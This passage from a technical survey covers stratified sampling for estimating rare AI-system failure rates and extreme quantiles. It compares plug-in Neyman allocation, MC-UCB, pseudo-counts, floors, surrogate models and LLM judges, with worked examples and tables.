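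The 2012 paper also warns against using too many strata. Adding strata lowers the minimum variance but leaves fewer runs for estimating each stratum's standard deviation. In the paper's option-pricing test, the error first fell and then rose as the number of strata increased. If the strata are intervals of a single variable and the expected outcome changes smoothly with it, the paper recommends on the order of $n^{1/4}$ strata, or about ten for 10,000 runs.

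### A faster rate under stronger assumptions

Yu, Zhai and Sra (2019), in *Near Optimal Stratified Sampling*, analyse two algorithms for estimating a classifier's accuracy from few labels. The first spends a fixed fraction of the budget equally on all strata and then follows the plug-in rule. The second resembles MC-UCB, but adds its bonus to the variance instead of the standard deviation. It always samples the stratum with the largest

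$$\frac{w_h^2}{n_h(n_h+1)}\Big(\hat\sigma_h^2+c\sqrt{\frac{\ln n}{n_h}}\Big),$$

where $c$ is a constant. Yu and colleagues prove that the regret of both algorithms is at most of order $K\ln n/n^2$, and that no algorithm can do better than $K/n^2$.

This is much faster than $n^{-4/3}$, but the proofs assume that every stratum's variance is at least some fixed positive level, and rare failures violate that assumption. Yu and colleagues say that their main results hold without the assumption, but the 2012 lower bound rules out the faster rate for any guarantee meant to cover all failure rates.

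Their two experiments each used ten strata. In one experiment, the classifier's accuracy in each stratum was a random number between 20% and 90%, so all the standard deviations were between 0.3 and 0.5. The other used a neural network on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with strata based on the network's confidence. The second algorithm did best most of the time. The first started well but fell back towards uniform sampling. A pure plug-in rule, which started without a proper pilot, did worst because it soon concentrated on a single stratum. So the plug-in rule can perform badly even when failures are common.

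### When the pilot shows no failures

Suppose category A in the four-category example fails once in 1,000 runs instead of once in 100,000. The overall failure probability $P$ is then 0.0011, and A accounts for 82% of it. The evaluator has 10,000 runs and starts with a pilot of 250 runs in each category.

The chance that A shows no failure in the pilot is $0.999^{250}$, or 78%, and B almost never shows one either. When neither shows a failure, the plug-in rule gives A and B no more runs and divides the remaining 9,000 between C and D. The final estimate is about 0.00019, with a calculated standard error of 0.000012. It looks precise even though it is 74 standard errors from the true value.

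If A really fails only once in 100,000 runs, the same rule performs very well. The estimate omits A and B, which contribute 9% of $P$, and the total error is about 10%. The two cases are hard to tell apart from a pilot, since A has no failures in 99.75% of pilots in this case and 78% in the other. A valid upper limit would reveal the problem, because after 250 runs without a failure, A's contribution to $P$ could still be as high as 3 × 0.9/250, or 0.011.

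A standard result on estimated variances explains why this happens. Kurtosis, the average fourth power of the deviation from the mean divided by the squared variance, measures how much of the variance comes from rare, large deviations. It is 3 for a normal distribution. Pettersson and Krumscheid (2021), in *Adaptive stratified sampling for non-smooth problems*, bound the chance that the observed variance in a stratum with $m$ runs is at most a fraction $\theta$ of the true one:

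$$\Pr(\hat\sigma^2\le\theta\sigma^2)\le\frac{\kappa-c_m}{m(1-\theta)^2+\kappa-c_m},\qquad c_m=\frac{m-3}{m-1},$$

where $\kappa$ is the kurtosis. The bound increases with $\kappa$. A failure indicator equals 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, so its fourth central moment is $p(1-p)^4+(1-p)p^4$, and dividing by $p^2(1-p)^2$ gives

$$\kappa=\frac{1}{p(1-p)}-3\approx\frac1p .$$

In the original example, the kurtosis is 8 in D, 98 in C, about 10,000 in B and about 100,000 in A. For an observed variance of zero ($\theta=0$), the bound is roughly $1/(1+mp)$. With 250 runs and a failure probability of 0.001, the bound is 80%, close to the actual probability of 78%. The risk therefore stays high until the expected number of failures in the stratum is well above one.

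Since the kurtosis is usually unknown, Pettersson and Krumscheid suggest a rule of thumb, such as the normal distribution's value of 3. Their alternative, a smoothed estimate from the data, also gives exactly 3 when all outcomes in a stratum are the same. A value of 3 is far too optimistic for rare failures. With $\kappa=3$, about 40 runs would seem enough to reduce the risk of a zero variance estimate to 5%, but at a failure probability of 0.001, 40 runs contain no failure, and so give a zero variance estimate, 96% of the time.

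The other methods so far share this weakness to different degrees. With Yamin's pilot size of $n^{2/3}$, each category gets 116 runs, and A shows no failure 89% of the time. GAFS-WL guarantees A only 100 runs. Jourdain and Etoré's first round is nearly proportional, so with rounds of 1,000 runs, A gets 897 of the first 1,000 and its chance of showing no failure falls to 41%, but D gets only two runs. If A then has no failures and another category has one, A gets a single run in each later round until one fails. At one failure per 1,000 runs, that would take 1,000 rounds on average. The minimum-variance guarantee holds in the limit but doesn't help with a budget of ten rounds.

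### MC-UCB before the first failure

MC-UCB avoids this trap because its bonus doesn't depend on seeing a failure. While no stratum has failed, every $\hat\sigma_h$ is zero, and the index is

$$B_h=\frac{2\beta\,w_h}{n_h^{3/2}} .$$

The algorithm always samples the stratum with the largest index, so it keeps the indices nearly equal. Then $n_h^{3/2}$ is proportional to $w_h$, and

$$n_h\propto w_h^{2/3}.$$

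The constant $\beta$ cancels. In the four-category example, 10,000 runs without a failure would divide into 7,858 for A, 1,693 for B, 365 for C and 84 for D. This allocation lies between proportional allocation, which gives D 10 runs, and an equal split.

An evaluator could also use this two-thirds rule from the start. With the original failure probabilities, its relative error is 33%, compared with 67.5% for proportional allocation and 30% for an equal split. If the samples contain no failures, the rule raises the upper limit on $P$ only from 0.00030 to 0.00034, while an equal split more than triples it. For an evaluator who knows only the weights, the rule is a good compromise between estimating $P$ and bounding it.

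The same argument applied to the second algorithm of Yu and colleagues gives $n_h$ proportional to $w_h^{4/5}$, because that algorithm adds its bonus to the variance. Stratum D would get 36 runs, and the relative error would be 43%.

MC-UCB reacts very slowly once failures appear. The bonus $2\beta/\sqrt{n_h}$ exceeds the standard deviation $\sqrt{p_h}$ until the stratum has produced about $n_hp_h = 4\beta^2$ failures, which is 184 for a budget of 10,000. If C and D fail at their expected rates, D ends up with 94 runs instead of 84, and C with 391 instead of 365. At this budget, MC-UCB with the recommended $\beta$ is in effect a fixed rule based on the weights.

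A smaller bonus makes the algorithm more responsive, but the proofs no longer apply. With a tenth of the recommended value and no failures yet in A or B, the algorithm still gives A about 7,470 runs, three quarters of the total, and gives B about 1,610, C 710 and D 210. The relative error is then 27%, compared with 24% for the optimal allocation.

### Floors, pseudo-counts and other remedies

A floor guarantees every stratum a minimum number of runs, but how much it helps depends on its size. The method in *Adaptive Neyman Allocation* (2023) has a very low floor. In the part of the analysis that deals with extreme estimates, an experiment has $n$ observations in $M$ stages, and a group whose estimated share is too small still gets a minimum of order $n^{1/M}$. For a budget of 10,000, that means around 100 observations with two stages and 10 with four, up to a constant. The analysis also relies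 on both groups' estimated variances being positive, which is unlikely when failures are rare.

Pettersson and Krumscheid guarantee each stratum a minimum number of runs that grows with the budget. They allocate a fraction $1-\alpha$ of the runs in proportion to stratum weight and the rest by Neyman's formula. Every stratum then gets at least $1-\alpha$ of the runs it would get under proportional allocation, however wrong the estimated standard deviations are. With $\alpha=1/2$, the variance is at most twice that of proportional allocation. If the estimates are right, it is also at most twice the minimum. They suggest starting with $\alpha$ at zero and raising it as the estimates become more reliable. They also recommend reserving one run per round for each stratum, as Jourdain and Etoré do.

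Another option is to abandon the formula for an equal split when either group's pilot standard deviation is zero. *On the Performance of the Neyman Allocation with Small Pilots* (2022) analyses this version. The switch never happens with continuous outcomes, but it nearly always happens with rare failures, because B alone has no failures in 97.5% of 250-run pilots.

Pseudo-counts are imaginary failures that the evaluator adds to the data before estimating the standard deviations. If a stratum has $k_h$ failures in $m$ runs, the formula uses $(k_h+a)/m$ as its failure rate. With $a=0.5$, a clean pilot of 250 runs gives an assumed rate of 1 in 500. All clean strata have this same assumed rate, so they share their runs in proportion to weight, and A gets nearly all the remaining runs. Yamin's midpoint rule has a closed form only for two groups, but as a rough guide here it gives almost the same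 division.

Using a smaller pseudo-count means assuming that clean strata are safer. With $a=0.005$, the assumed rate is 1 in 50,000. The shares depend on the square root of $a$, so $a$ needs to be right only to within a factor of about ten. The evaluator uses the pseudo-counts to set the allocation but not to estimate $P$.

The table compares these remedies after a pilot in which A and B had no failures and C and D failed at their true rates. The first four numeric columns give total runs, including any pilot runs. The last two give the relative error each allocation would have if the evaluator had fixed it in advance, for each of A's two possible failure probabilities.

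| Rule | A | B | C | D | Error if $p_A$ = 0.00001 | Error if $p_A$ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plug-in | 250 | 250 | 7,116 | 2,384 | 91% | 164% |
| Equal split as fallback | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 | 30% | 52% |
| Half proportional, half plug-in | 4,500 | 450 | 3,790 | 1,260 | 30% | 39% |
| Pseudo-count of 0.5 | 8,636 | 864 | 250 | 250 | 35% | 29% |
| Pseudo-count of 0.005 | 7,158 | 716 | 1,593 | 533 | 26% | 31% |
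| Two-thirds power of weight | 7,858 | 1,693 | 365 | 84 | 33% | 30% |
| MC-UCB with a tenth of the bonus | 7,468 | 1,609 | 715 | 208 | 27% | 30% |

The lowest possible errors are 24% in the first case and 28% in the second. All the remedies do far better than the plug-in rule, and the ones that do well in both cases give A at least 70% of the runs. They differ mainly in how they treat C and D. The small pseudo-count does best in the original example, but only because its assumed rate for clean strata happens to lie between the true rates of A and B. An evaluator who knows nothing about the true rates loses little by using the two-thirds rule. A cheaper model that predicts failures can give better starting values than any of these conventions.

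### Bias from adaptive sample sizes

The stratified estimator can become biased downward when the number of runs in a stratum depends on that stratum's own results. If A shows no failures early on, the plug-in rule stops sampling it, and its estimate stays too low. If A shows one early, the rule gives it thousands more runs, which correct the high estimate.

In the example with $p_A=0.001$, A has no failures in 78% of pilots, and its estimated rate is then zero. In the other 22%, A gets nearly all of the remaining 9,000 runs. When pilot and main runs are pooled, A's estimated rate averages 0.00024 over many repetitions, about a quarter of the true value. The overall estimate averages about 0.0004 instead of 0.0011.

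Adaptive sampling also complicates the variance. The mean squared error of the overall estimate is

$$\sum_h w_h^2\,\mathrm E(\hat p_h-p_h)^2+\sum_{h\ne j}w_hw_j\,\mathrm E\big[(\hat p_h-p_h)(\hat p_j-p_j)\big].$$

With fixed sample sizes, the errors in different strata are independent and average zero, so the second sum is zero. With adaptive sample sizes, the errors can be correlated, because a failure in one stratum leaves fewer runs for the others. The 2011 analysis of MC-UCB covered only the first sum. Carpentier and colleagues added the second in 2015, which led to their weaker rate of $n^{-7/6}$. They don't know whether that rate is the best possible.

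They also note that the second sum is exactly zero for MC-UCB if the outcomes in every stratum are distributed symmetrically around their mean. The observed standard deviation then does not indicate whether the observed mean is too high or too low, so choosing sample sizes by standard deviation introduces no bias. A failure indicator is symmetric only at a failure probability of 50%. When failures are rare, a low observed rate and a low observed standard deviation always occur together, so the bias is most serious. The bias disappears in large samples, as Jourdain and Etoré's result implies, but a sample is large enough only if it includes many failures in each stratum.

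One way to get a strictly unbiased estimate is to use the pilot only to choose the allocation and calculate the estimate from the main round. The main round's sample sizes are fixed once the pilot is done, so the estimate is unbiased as long as every stratum gets at least one new run. Discarding a pilot of 1,000 runs out of 10,000 raises the variance by 11%. The evaluator can avoid part of this loss by averaging the estimates from the pilot and the main round with weights chosen beforehand, such as 10% and 90%. This average is unbiased because both estimates are.

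If the shares change after every run, the evaluator can instead choose each run's stratum at random, with probabilities based on earlier results. Let $h_t$ be the stratum of run $t$, $q_t$ the probability with which the evaluator chose it, and $y_t$ the outcome (1 for a failure, 0 otherwise). The estimate

$$\hat P=\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^{n}\frac{w_{h_t}}{q_t}\,y_t$$

is unbiased however the probabilities change, provided that none of them is ever zero for a stratum with positive weight. This is inverse-probability weighting, with the probabilities in force at the time of each run.

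An unbiased estimate can still be useless, because every individual result can be far from the truth. Suppose A has no failures in the pilot, the evaluator discards the pilot data, and A gets a single new run. In 999 out of 1,000 such evaluations, that run succeeds and the estimate omits A. In the remaining one, it fails and adds 0.9 to the estimate.

A large floor deals with both problems. If the evaluator assigns half of the 10,000 runs in proportion to weight and keeps the pilot data, A's estimated rate is about 2% too low on average when $p_A=0.001$. This bias is negligible compared with a relative error of 30% or more, so there is little reason to discard the pilot data.

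## Setting the allocation from a cheaper model or an automatic score

A surrogate is a cheaper model or an automatic score that predicts where the tested system will fail. The evaluator can use it to set the allocation before running the tested system, whereas a pilot would probably show no failures in the largest categories. The evaluator applies the surrogate to a large pool of inputs, sorts the inputs into strata by predicted risk, and puts the predicted failure rates into Neyman's formula. Each stratum's weight is its share of the pool.

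The predicted rates can be far from the true ones and still give a good allocation, because Neyman allocation depends only on the ratios of the standard deviations between strata. In the four-category example, suppose a weaker model fails in 0.1% of runs in A, 1% in B, 20% in C and 50% in D. These rates are too high by a factor of 100 in A and B, 20 in C and 5 in D. An allocation based on them gives A 69% of the runs, B 22%, C 9% and D 1%. With 10,000 runs, the relative error is 27%, compared with 24% for the optimal allocation. The weaker model's rates also take far fewer runs to measure. To expect ten failures in A, an evaluator needs 10,000 runs of the weaker model but a million runs of the tested system.

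A poor surrogate makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, as long as the evaluator draws inputs at random within each stratum. The surrogate affects only the strata and the allocation, and the stratified estimator is unbiased for any choice of these. The estimate can be biased if the evaluator tests only the inputs with the highest predicted risk, because the other inputs then have no chance of selection.

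### Strata from a smaller model's uncertainty

*Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, from May 2026, uses a small language model as a surrogate for a larger one. The small model answers every question in a benchmark ten times. The method groups the ten answers by meaning and calculates their semantic entropy, which is zero if all ten mean the same thing and rises as they spread over more meanings. Questions with zero entropy form one stratum, and the method divides the rest into four strata of equal size.

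The allocation uses a second measure, self-consistency, which is the share of the ten answers that match the most common one. If $p_h$ is the average self-consistency in stratum $h$, which contains $N_h$ questions, the number of questions to label there is

$$n_h\propto N_h\Big(\sqrt{p_h(1-p_h)}+0.75\Big).$$

The square root is a proxy for the unknown standard deviation of the larger model's results. The constant keeps a stratum from getting almost no labels when the small model's answers nearly always agree.

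The paper tests the method on four benchmarks with pairs of Qwen or GPT-5.4 models. With 70 labels, the mean squared error was up to 28% lower than with uniform sampling. The table shows how many labels each approach needed to reach the same error.

| Benchmark | Questions | Labels, uniform sampling | Labels, new method | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Redux (academic subjects) | 3,000 | 200 | 144 | 28.0% |
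| MMLU-Pro (harder reasoning) | 12,032 | 340 | 266 | 21.8% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate science) | 198 | 30 | 22 | 26.7% |
| MMBench (questions about images) | 4,329 | 80 | 68 | 15.0% |

The average saving is 22.9%, but the predicted standard deviations seem to account for only a small part of it. On MMLU-Redux, the method's error averaged about 84% of uniform sampling's. Using the same strata but allocating labels by the square root of stratum size gave 86.3%, and allocating them with the true standard deviations, the theoretical optimum, gave 82.8%. Differences this small may be chance, since 3,000 repetitions leave each mean squared error uncertain by about 2.6%. At 100 labels, the method's error was lower than the theoretical optimum's, at 80.7% compared with 85.7%.

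The constant of 0.75 keeps the design close to proportional allocation. The square root can't exceed 0.5, so the bracketed term lies between 0.75 and 1.25, and no question is more than 1.67 times as likely to be chosen as any other. No stratum can get more than 1.67 times its proportional share, so the variance can't fall more than 40% below that of proportional allocation. The paper tested constants from 0.5 to 5 and found little difference between 0.5 and 1, but worse results above 1.

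This works for measuring accuracy but not for estimating rare failures. In the four-category example, using the same constant with the true failure probabilities gives D 14 of 10,000 runs, and the relative error is 61%, only slightly better than the 67.5% from proportional allocation. A constant of 0.005, similar to the standard deviations in A and B, gives D 307 runs and reduces the relative error to 26%.

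The paper also tested importance weighting, which earlier active-testing methods used. This is inverse-probability weighting in which each question has its own selection probability, based on the small model's uncertainty. It did no better than uniform sampling on any of the four benchmarks, whether the uncertainty came from semantic entropy or from individual words. The paper attributes this to questions on which the small model is confident but the larger model is not. Like misfiled inputs in a lightly sampled category, these questions rarely enter the sample but dominate the estimate when they do.

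The stratified method also weights results by their chance of selection, but its weights differ by a factor of at most 1.67. The experiments therefore don't show whether the strata or the limited range of weights caused the difference in results. Importance weighting with a similar minimum probability might have worked as well.

### Scores from the tested model itself

*Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (Asgari, Olsthoorn and Panichella, 2026) compares 13 ways of choosing test cases for 17 models that classify computer code. The models are meant to detect duplicated functions, security vulnerabilities or "technical debt", meaning shortcuts that make code hard to maintain. Twelve of the methods use a risk score, and the study tried each with seven scores. The scores come from the tested model's outputs or internal activations, so the evaluator still has to run the model on every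 input, and the methods reduce only the number of inputs that experts have to label.

The table gives results for technical debt with 200 labels. The ranges cover the seven scores.

| Method | Error in estimated accuracy | Failures found |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 0.034 | 80 |
| Strata spread across the range of the score (KCenterHT) | 0.021–0.030 | 79–80 |
| Strata with Neyman allocation | 0.022–0.074 | 67–92 |
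| MC-UCB | 0.038–0.044 | 91–126 |
| Unequal probabilities (RHC sampling) | 0.061–0.132 | 84–119 |
| Unequal probabilities (pivotal sampling) | 0.222–0.260 | 62–71 |

KCenterHT had a smaller error than random sampling on all three tasks with every score, but it found no more failures. RHC sampling, which favours inputs with high scores, usually found many more failures but estimated accuracy much less well. MC-UCB never had a smaller error than random sampling. Neyman allocation did better than random sampling when the score measured how close an input was to training examples of other classes, and worse when the score was the model's confidence.

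These results support the warning about unequal weights, although one unequal-probability method that Asgari and colleagues tested did about as well as random sampling. They are weak evidence about rare failures, because most of the models were wrong on a quarter to a half of the inputs or more. The exception was a model that finds duplicated code, which was wrong only 1% of the time. Stratifying by its confidence gave an estimation error of 0.005, compared with 0.007 from the formula for plain sampling, so the relative error was about 50% instead of 70%. This is encouraging, but it comes from one model and 30 repetitions, with about two failures expected per sample.

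### Automatic judges

Sometimes running the system is cheap and judging its output is expensive. A language model can then act as a judge and rate every output, while human experts rate only a sample. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, uses the judge's ratings to predict the missing human ones and corrects the result with the differences found in the sample. What matters for the allocation is then the part of the human ratings that the judge can't predict. If the judge explains a fraction $R_h^2$ of their variance in stratum $h$, the best number of human ratings is

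$$n_h\propto w_h\,\sigma_h\sqrt{1-R_h^2}.$$

In one of Kim's examples, the judge explains 80% of the variance in one group of 500 outputs and 30% in another. The best design uses 33 human ratings in the first group and 61 in the second, and is as precise as 200 human ratings without a judge. Most of this gain comes from the judge's predictions rather than the unequal split. Kim calculates that letting the sampling rate differ between groups saves up to 12.9% of the human ratings when the judge explains 80% of the variance in one group and 10% in the other, but barely 2% when it explains 60% and 30%.

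For rare failures, even a good judge explains very little of the variance. Suppose the judge flags a share $t$ of all failures and a share $f$ of all successes, so that it flags $q=f+(t-f)P$ of all outputs. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, give the squared correlation between its flags and the true labels as

$$R^2=\frac{(t-f)^2\,P(1-P)}{q(1-q)}.$$

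With $P=0.000208$, a judge that catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 1% of successes has an $R^2$ of 1.6%. Nearly all its flags are false alarms, so using them to correct a plain random sample would cut the variance by less than 2%.

The same judge is much more useful for defining strata. It flags about 1% of outputs, and these contain 90% of the failures. Treating flagged and unflagged outputs as two strata, with the best allocation between them, cuts the variance by 83%. When failures are rare, the evaluator should use the judge mainly to decide where to sample.

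Shen and colleagues combine strata with a correction for the judge's errors. They group outputs by the judge's confidence, estimate its error rates in each group from a few human labels, and restrict those rates to a plausible range. In tests on unsafe replies and toxic comments, the method lowered the mean squared error by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative. Unlike the stratified estimator, theirs can be biased if the assumed range is wrong. They show that an error in the assumed false-positive rate matters $(1-P)/P$ times as much as an equal error in the assumed detection rate, or about 4,800 times as much in the four-category example. In that example, an error of 0.1 percentage points in the false-positive rate is almost five times $P$.

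### Cheap models in structural reliability

Engineers have used surrogates on failures that really are rare. Xu and Spence (2025), in *Adaptive Machine Learning-Driven Multi-Fidelity Stratified Sampling for Failure Analysis*, estimate the chance that a 37-storey steel frame sways too far in a once-in-10,000-years storm. They consider four sway limits at different floors, and the frame exceeds each one in roughly 3 to 8 of every 10,000 such storms.

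The method uses two cheap models, one to define the strata and one to correct the estimate:

1. A simple elastic model calculates the bending force at the base of the building for 6 million simulated storms. Xu and Spence divide the storms into ten strata by this force. The top stratum holds the most extreme 0.1%.
2. They run the full simulation on 13 storms from each stratum and train a neural network on the results. The network is about 10,000 times cheaper to run than the full simulation.
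3. They run the full simulation on 11 new storms per stratum and the network on about 4,000 per stratum, and combine the two.

The combined estimate for stratum $h$ is

$$\hat p_h=\bar y_h+a_h\big(\bar z_h^{\,\text{large}}-\bar z_h^{\,\text{small}}\big),$$

where $\bar y_h$ is the failure rate in the 11 full simulations, $\bar z_h^{\,\text{small}}$ is the network's rate on the same 11 storms, and $\bar z_h^{\,\text{large}}$ is its rate on the large set. The multiplier $a_h$ depends on how closely the two models agree. If the network predicts too many failures, both of its averages are too high by the same amount on average, so the error cancels.

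Counting the training runs, the method uses 24 full simulations per stratum. Xu and Spence calculate that stratified sampling without the network would need 150 for the same precision, so the network makes the method 6.15 times as fast. The strata themselves save much more. The comparison run without the network used 1,500 full simulations and had relative errors of 9% to 13%. Plain sampling would need roughly 90,000 to 170,000 simulations for that, or 60 to 115 times as many. (Part of this gain comes from smoothing the boundary between failure and success.)

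These savings are far larger than the 15% to 28% for language models on exam questions, for two reasons. The failures are rare, so separating risky inputs helps more. The surrogate is also physically related to the failure, since a storm that puts little force on the base is unlikely to bend the building far.

This study ran the same number of full simulations in every stratum instead of using the surrogates to set the allocation, although the network's predictions could have supplied standard deviations for Neyman's formula. The calculation of the factor of 6.15 also assumes that the two models' failures are as strongly correlated as their peak displacements (0.96). For all four limits, the combined estimate was 17% to 25% below the comparison run, and for one of them the gap was 2.4 times the combined standard error. The four results share the same simulations, so the consistent gap could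 be due to chance, but the stated errors may also be too small.

### Predicting failures from weaker systems

Unlike a building, whose physics is known, a learned system usually has no simple quantity that predicts its failures. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018), Jonathan Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind trained a model to predict failures in simulated driving and in control of a simulated humanoid body. A well-trained agent fails too rarely to provide enough training examples, so they used weaker agents, including versions from earlier in training, which fail much more often. They then tested the final agent mainly in situations where the predicted chance of failure was high, and weighted the results to correct for the uneven sampling. This found failures and estimated their rate orders of magnitude faster than plain sampling.

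The best selection probabilities follow Neyman's rule, with every situation as its own stratum. The gain depends on the final agent failing in the same kinds of situation as the weaker agents used to train the predictor. If training removes the common failures and leaves different ones, the predictor assigns runs to the wrong situations.

Recent work on language models uses results from other models instead of earlier versions of the same one. *FailureScope* (Saban, 2026) groups benchmark tasks by which of 18 models fail on them, then predicts a new model's weaknesses from the most similar model in the collection. Given one group in which the new model fails more than half the time and one in which it doesn't, the method ranks the first higher 88% of the time, compared with 74% for a majority vote of the other models. A related method that averages five similar models scored 51% for one model,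 Yi-34B, which is about the same as guessing.

Saban also compares two ways of dividing test tasks among 25 groups. The aim is to rank the groups by how badly a model does in them. Kendall's $\tau$ measures the accuracy of the ranking and is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0 for a random one.

| Tasks | 10 | 25 | 50 | 100 | 250 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to group size, with a minimum per group | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
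| Equal | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

Equal allocation does slightly better with 100 or more tasks, which makes sense when every group's own result matters. The results for small budgets are hard to interpret. Each group needs at least three tasks, or 75 for all 25 groups, so ten tasks aren't enough to rank them all. The groups in this comparison also came from data that included the tested model. When Saban left that model out, the proportional method scored only 0.33 with ten tasks.

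The underlying data are also doubtful, because many of the recorded failures are probably grading errors. All four of the strong models used to select difficult tasks failed 356 of 500 MMLU questions, though such models usually score around 90% on that exam.

### Failures that the surrogate misses

In one group of 21 simulated dialogues in Saban's data, GPT-5.4 failed 99% of the time and the other four models never failed. Saban suspects a fault in the test set-up for GPT-5.4, but a surrogate based on the other models would have missed the problem whatever its cause. Saban also notes that predictions from similar models get worse when the new model is much stronger than the others, and does not claim that groups built from small models would carry over to the strongest ones. Both cautions apply when an evaluator uses a small surrogate for a new frontier model.

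The share of failures that the surrogate catches limits how much it can help, as with any small category that the evaluator oversamples. Suppose a surrogate flags 1% of inputs in a system with the same overall failure probability as the example, 0.000208. The table shows the number of runs needed for a relative error of 10%, compared with 480,700 for plain sampling.

| Share of failures among flagged inputs | Best share of runs for unflagged inputs | Runs with the best split | Runs with an equal split |
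|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91% | 288,000 | 481,000 |
| 80% | 83% | 137,000 | 198,000 |
| 90% | 77% | 80,000 | 104,000 |
| 99% | 50% | 19,000 | 19,000 |
| 100% | 0% | 4,700 | 9,400 |

Raising the flagged share of failures from 90% to 99% saves more than three quarters of the runs. At 90%, most runs still belong in the unflagged inputs, because those inputs make up 99% of use. An equal split is reasonable when the share is unknown, since it never needs more than twice the minimum number of runs.

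The evaluator usually can't tell from the results which row applies. Suppose the surrogate catches half of the failures, and the evaluator splits 10,000 runs equally between flagged and unflagged inputs. The flagged inputs produce about 52 failures, and the unflagged inputs produce none in 59% of evaluations. In those evaluations, the estimate is about 0.0001, half the true value, but its calculated relative error is only 14%.

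None of these studies tested surrogate-based allocation on language-model failures rarer than about 1%, so nobody knows which row of the table is typical. The share of failures that the surrogate flags may well fall over a system's development, because developers fix the failures their automated tools find and leave the rest. If 5,000 unflagged runs produce no failures, the upper limit on the unflagged inputs' contribution to $P$ is 3 × 0.99/5,000, or about 0.0006, which is almost three times the true $P$. An evaluator who relies on a surrogate should report this limit next to the estimate.

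## Allocation for an extreme quantile

So far, every run has either failed or not. Outcomes can also vary in severity, as portfolio losses and the lengths of runaway replies do, and the evaluator may want to know how bad the worst ones are. An extreme quantile is the severity that outcomes exceed with only a small chosen probability $\delta$, such as 1 in 10,000. The evaluator fixes $\delta$ and estimates the severity, whereas estimating a failure probability means fixing a severity and estimating how often outcomes exceed it.

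### The stratified estimate and its variance

Let $p_h(x)$ be the probability that one run in stratum $h$ has a severity above $x$. The overall probability is $P(x)=\sum_h w_h\,p_h(x)$, and the quantile $\xi$ is the severity at which $P(\xi)=\delta$.

To estimate $\xi$, the evaluator gives each run in stratum $h$ the weight $w_h/n_h$, sorts all runs from most to least severe, and adds up the weights from the top. The estimate is the severity at which the total first exceeds $\delta$. *A Tutorial on Quantile Estimation via Monte Carlo*, by Dong and Nakayama, describes the general method behind this procedure, which is to estimate the distribution of severity and then invert it. The estimate of $P(x)$ is unbiased at any fixed $x$, but the quantile estimate usually has some bias.

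Its variance follows from a short argument. Close to $\xi$, the estimated curve is roughly the true curve shifted up or down. Let $g(\xi)$ be the probability density of severity at $\xi$, which is the rate at which $P(x)$ falls there. If the estimated exceedance probability is too high by $e$, the curve crosses $\delta$ too far out by about $e/g(\xi)$. In large samples, therefore,

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\xi)\approx\frac{1}{g(\xi)^2}\sum_h\frac{w_h^2\,p_h(\xi)\,(1-p_h(\xi))}{n_h}.$$

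*Confidence intervals for quantiles when applying variance-reduction techniques* proves that such estimates are approximately normal under stratified sampling and constructs confidence intervals for them.

The density depends on the system and its use, so the allocation affects only the sum. That sum is the variance of an ordinary failure estimate, with "severity exceeds $\xi$" as the failure. The best division is therefore Neyman's for that event:

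$$n_h\propto w_h\sqrt{p_h(\xi)\,(1-p_h(\xi))}.$$

The square root is zero if all of a stratum's outcomes lie on the same side of $\xi$. Such strata need almost no runs, because the evaluator already knows what they contribute. For a given weight, a stratum needs the most runs when half of its outcomes lie below $\xi$.

The density does affect how many runs the evaluator needs in total. In *Some Asymptotic Regimes for Quantile Estimation*, Nakayama and Tuffin (2024) calculate relative errors for plain sampling from distributions with the same median. For the 1-in-10,000 quantile and 10,000 runs, their figures come to 4% for a normal distribution, 11% for an exponential one and 51% for a Pareto distribution with a tail index of 2. The relative error of the estimated exceedance probability is 100% in all three cases. These percentages are rough because they come from large-sample formulas, and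 10,000 runs produce on average only one outcome beyond the quantile.

### The four categories at three depths

For the four-category example, suppose severity is exponentially distributed in each category, scaled so that a failure is a severity above 1. Then $p_h(x)=p_h^{\,x}$. In D, one run in 10 exceeds a severity of 1 and one in 100 exceeds 2. In A, these figures are one in 100,000 and one in 10 billion. The table gives the best allocation for three quantiles and the factor by which it reduces the variance compared with plain sampling.

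| Probability of exceeding the quantile | Quantile | A | B | C | D | Variance reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.70 | 73.7% | 16.4% | 8.0% | 1.8% | 2 times |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.20 | 43.2% | 17.3% | 27.6% | 11.9% | 24 times |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2.03 | 3.8% | 4.0% | 42.9% | 49.4% | 266 times |

As the target quantile becomes more extreme, runs shift from A to C and D, because severity falls off fastest in A. A covers 90% of use but needs less than 4% of the runs for the 1-in-100,000 quantile. This allocation depends heavily on the assumed exponential shape, and an evaluator who is wrong about A's tail would give too few runs to the largest category.

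With 10,000 runs and the best allocation, the relative error of the 1-in-10,000 quantile is 5%, compared with about 25% for plain sampling. Each of A's 4,324 runs has a weight of 0.9/4,324, or 0.00021, which is more than $\delta$, so the estimated quantile can never be lower than the largest severity seen in A. That severity is typically about 0.76, well below 1.20. It exceeds the true quantile in only 0.4% of evaluations, and in those a single run makes the estimate too high.

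### Unknown and multiple targets

The best allocation depends on $p_h(\xi)$, but $\xi$ is the quantile the evaluator is trying to estimate. The usual solution is to start with a rough allocation, estimate $\xi$, recalculate the shares at that estimate, use them for the next runs, and repeat.

The first guess of the quantile can be moderately wrong without raising the variance much. In the example, the Neyman shares for the failure probability, which correspond to a guess of 1 instead of 1.20, raise the variance of the 1-in-10,000 quantile by only 14%. The shares for the 1-in-1,000 quantile give 2.2 times the minimum variance, and those for the 1-in-100,000 quantile give 5.9 times. Guessing too high is worse here because it leaves too few runs for A. An evaluator with no good guess should therefore start with a low one and raise it. As with failure probabilities, every stratum also needs a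 minimum allocation, in case it has produced no severe outcomes yet.

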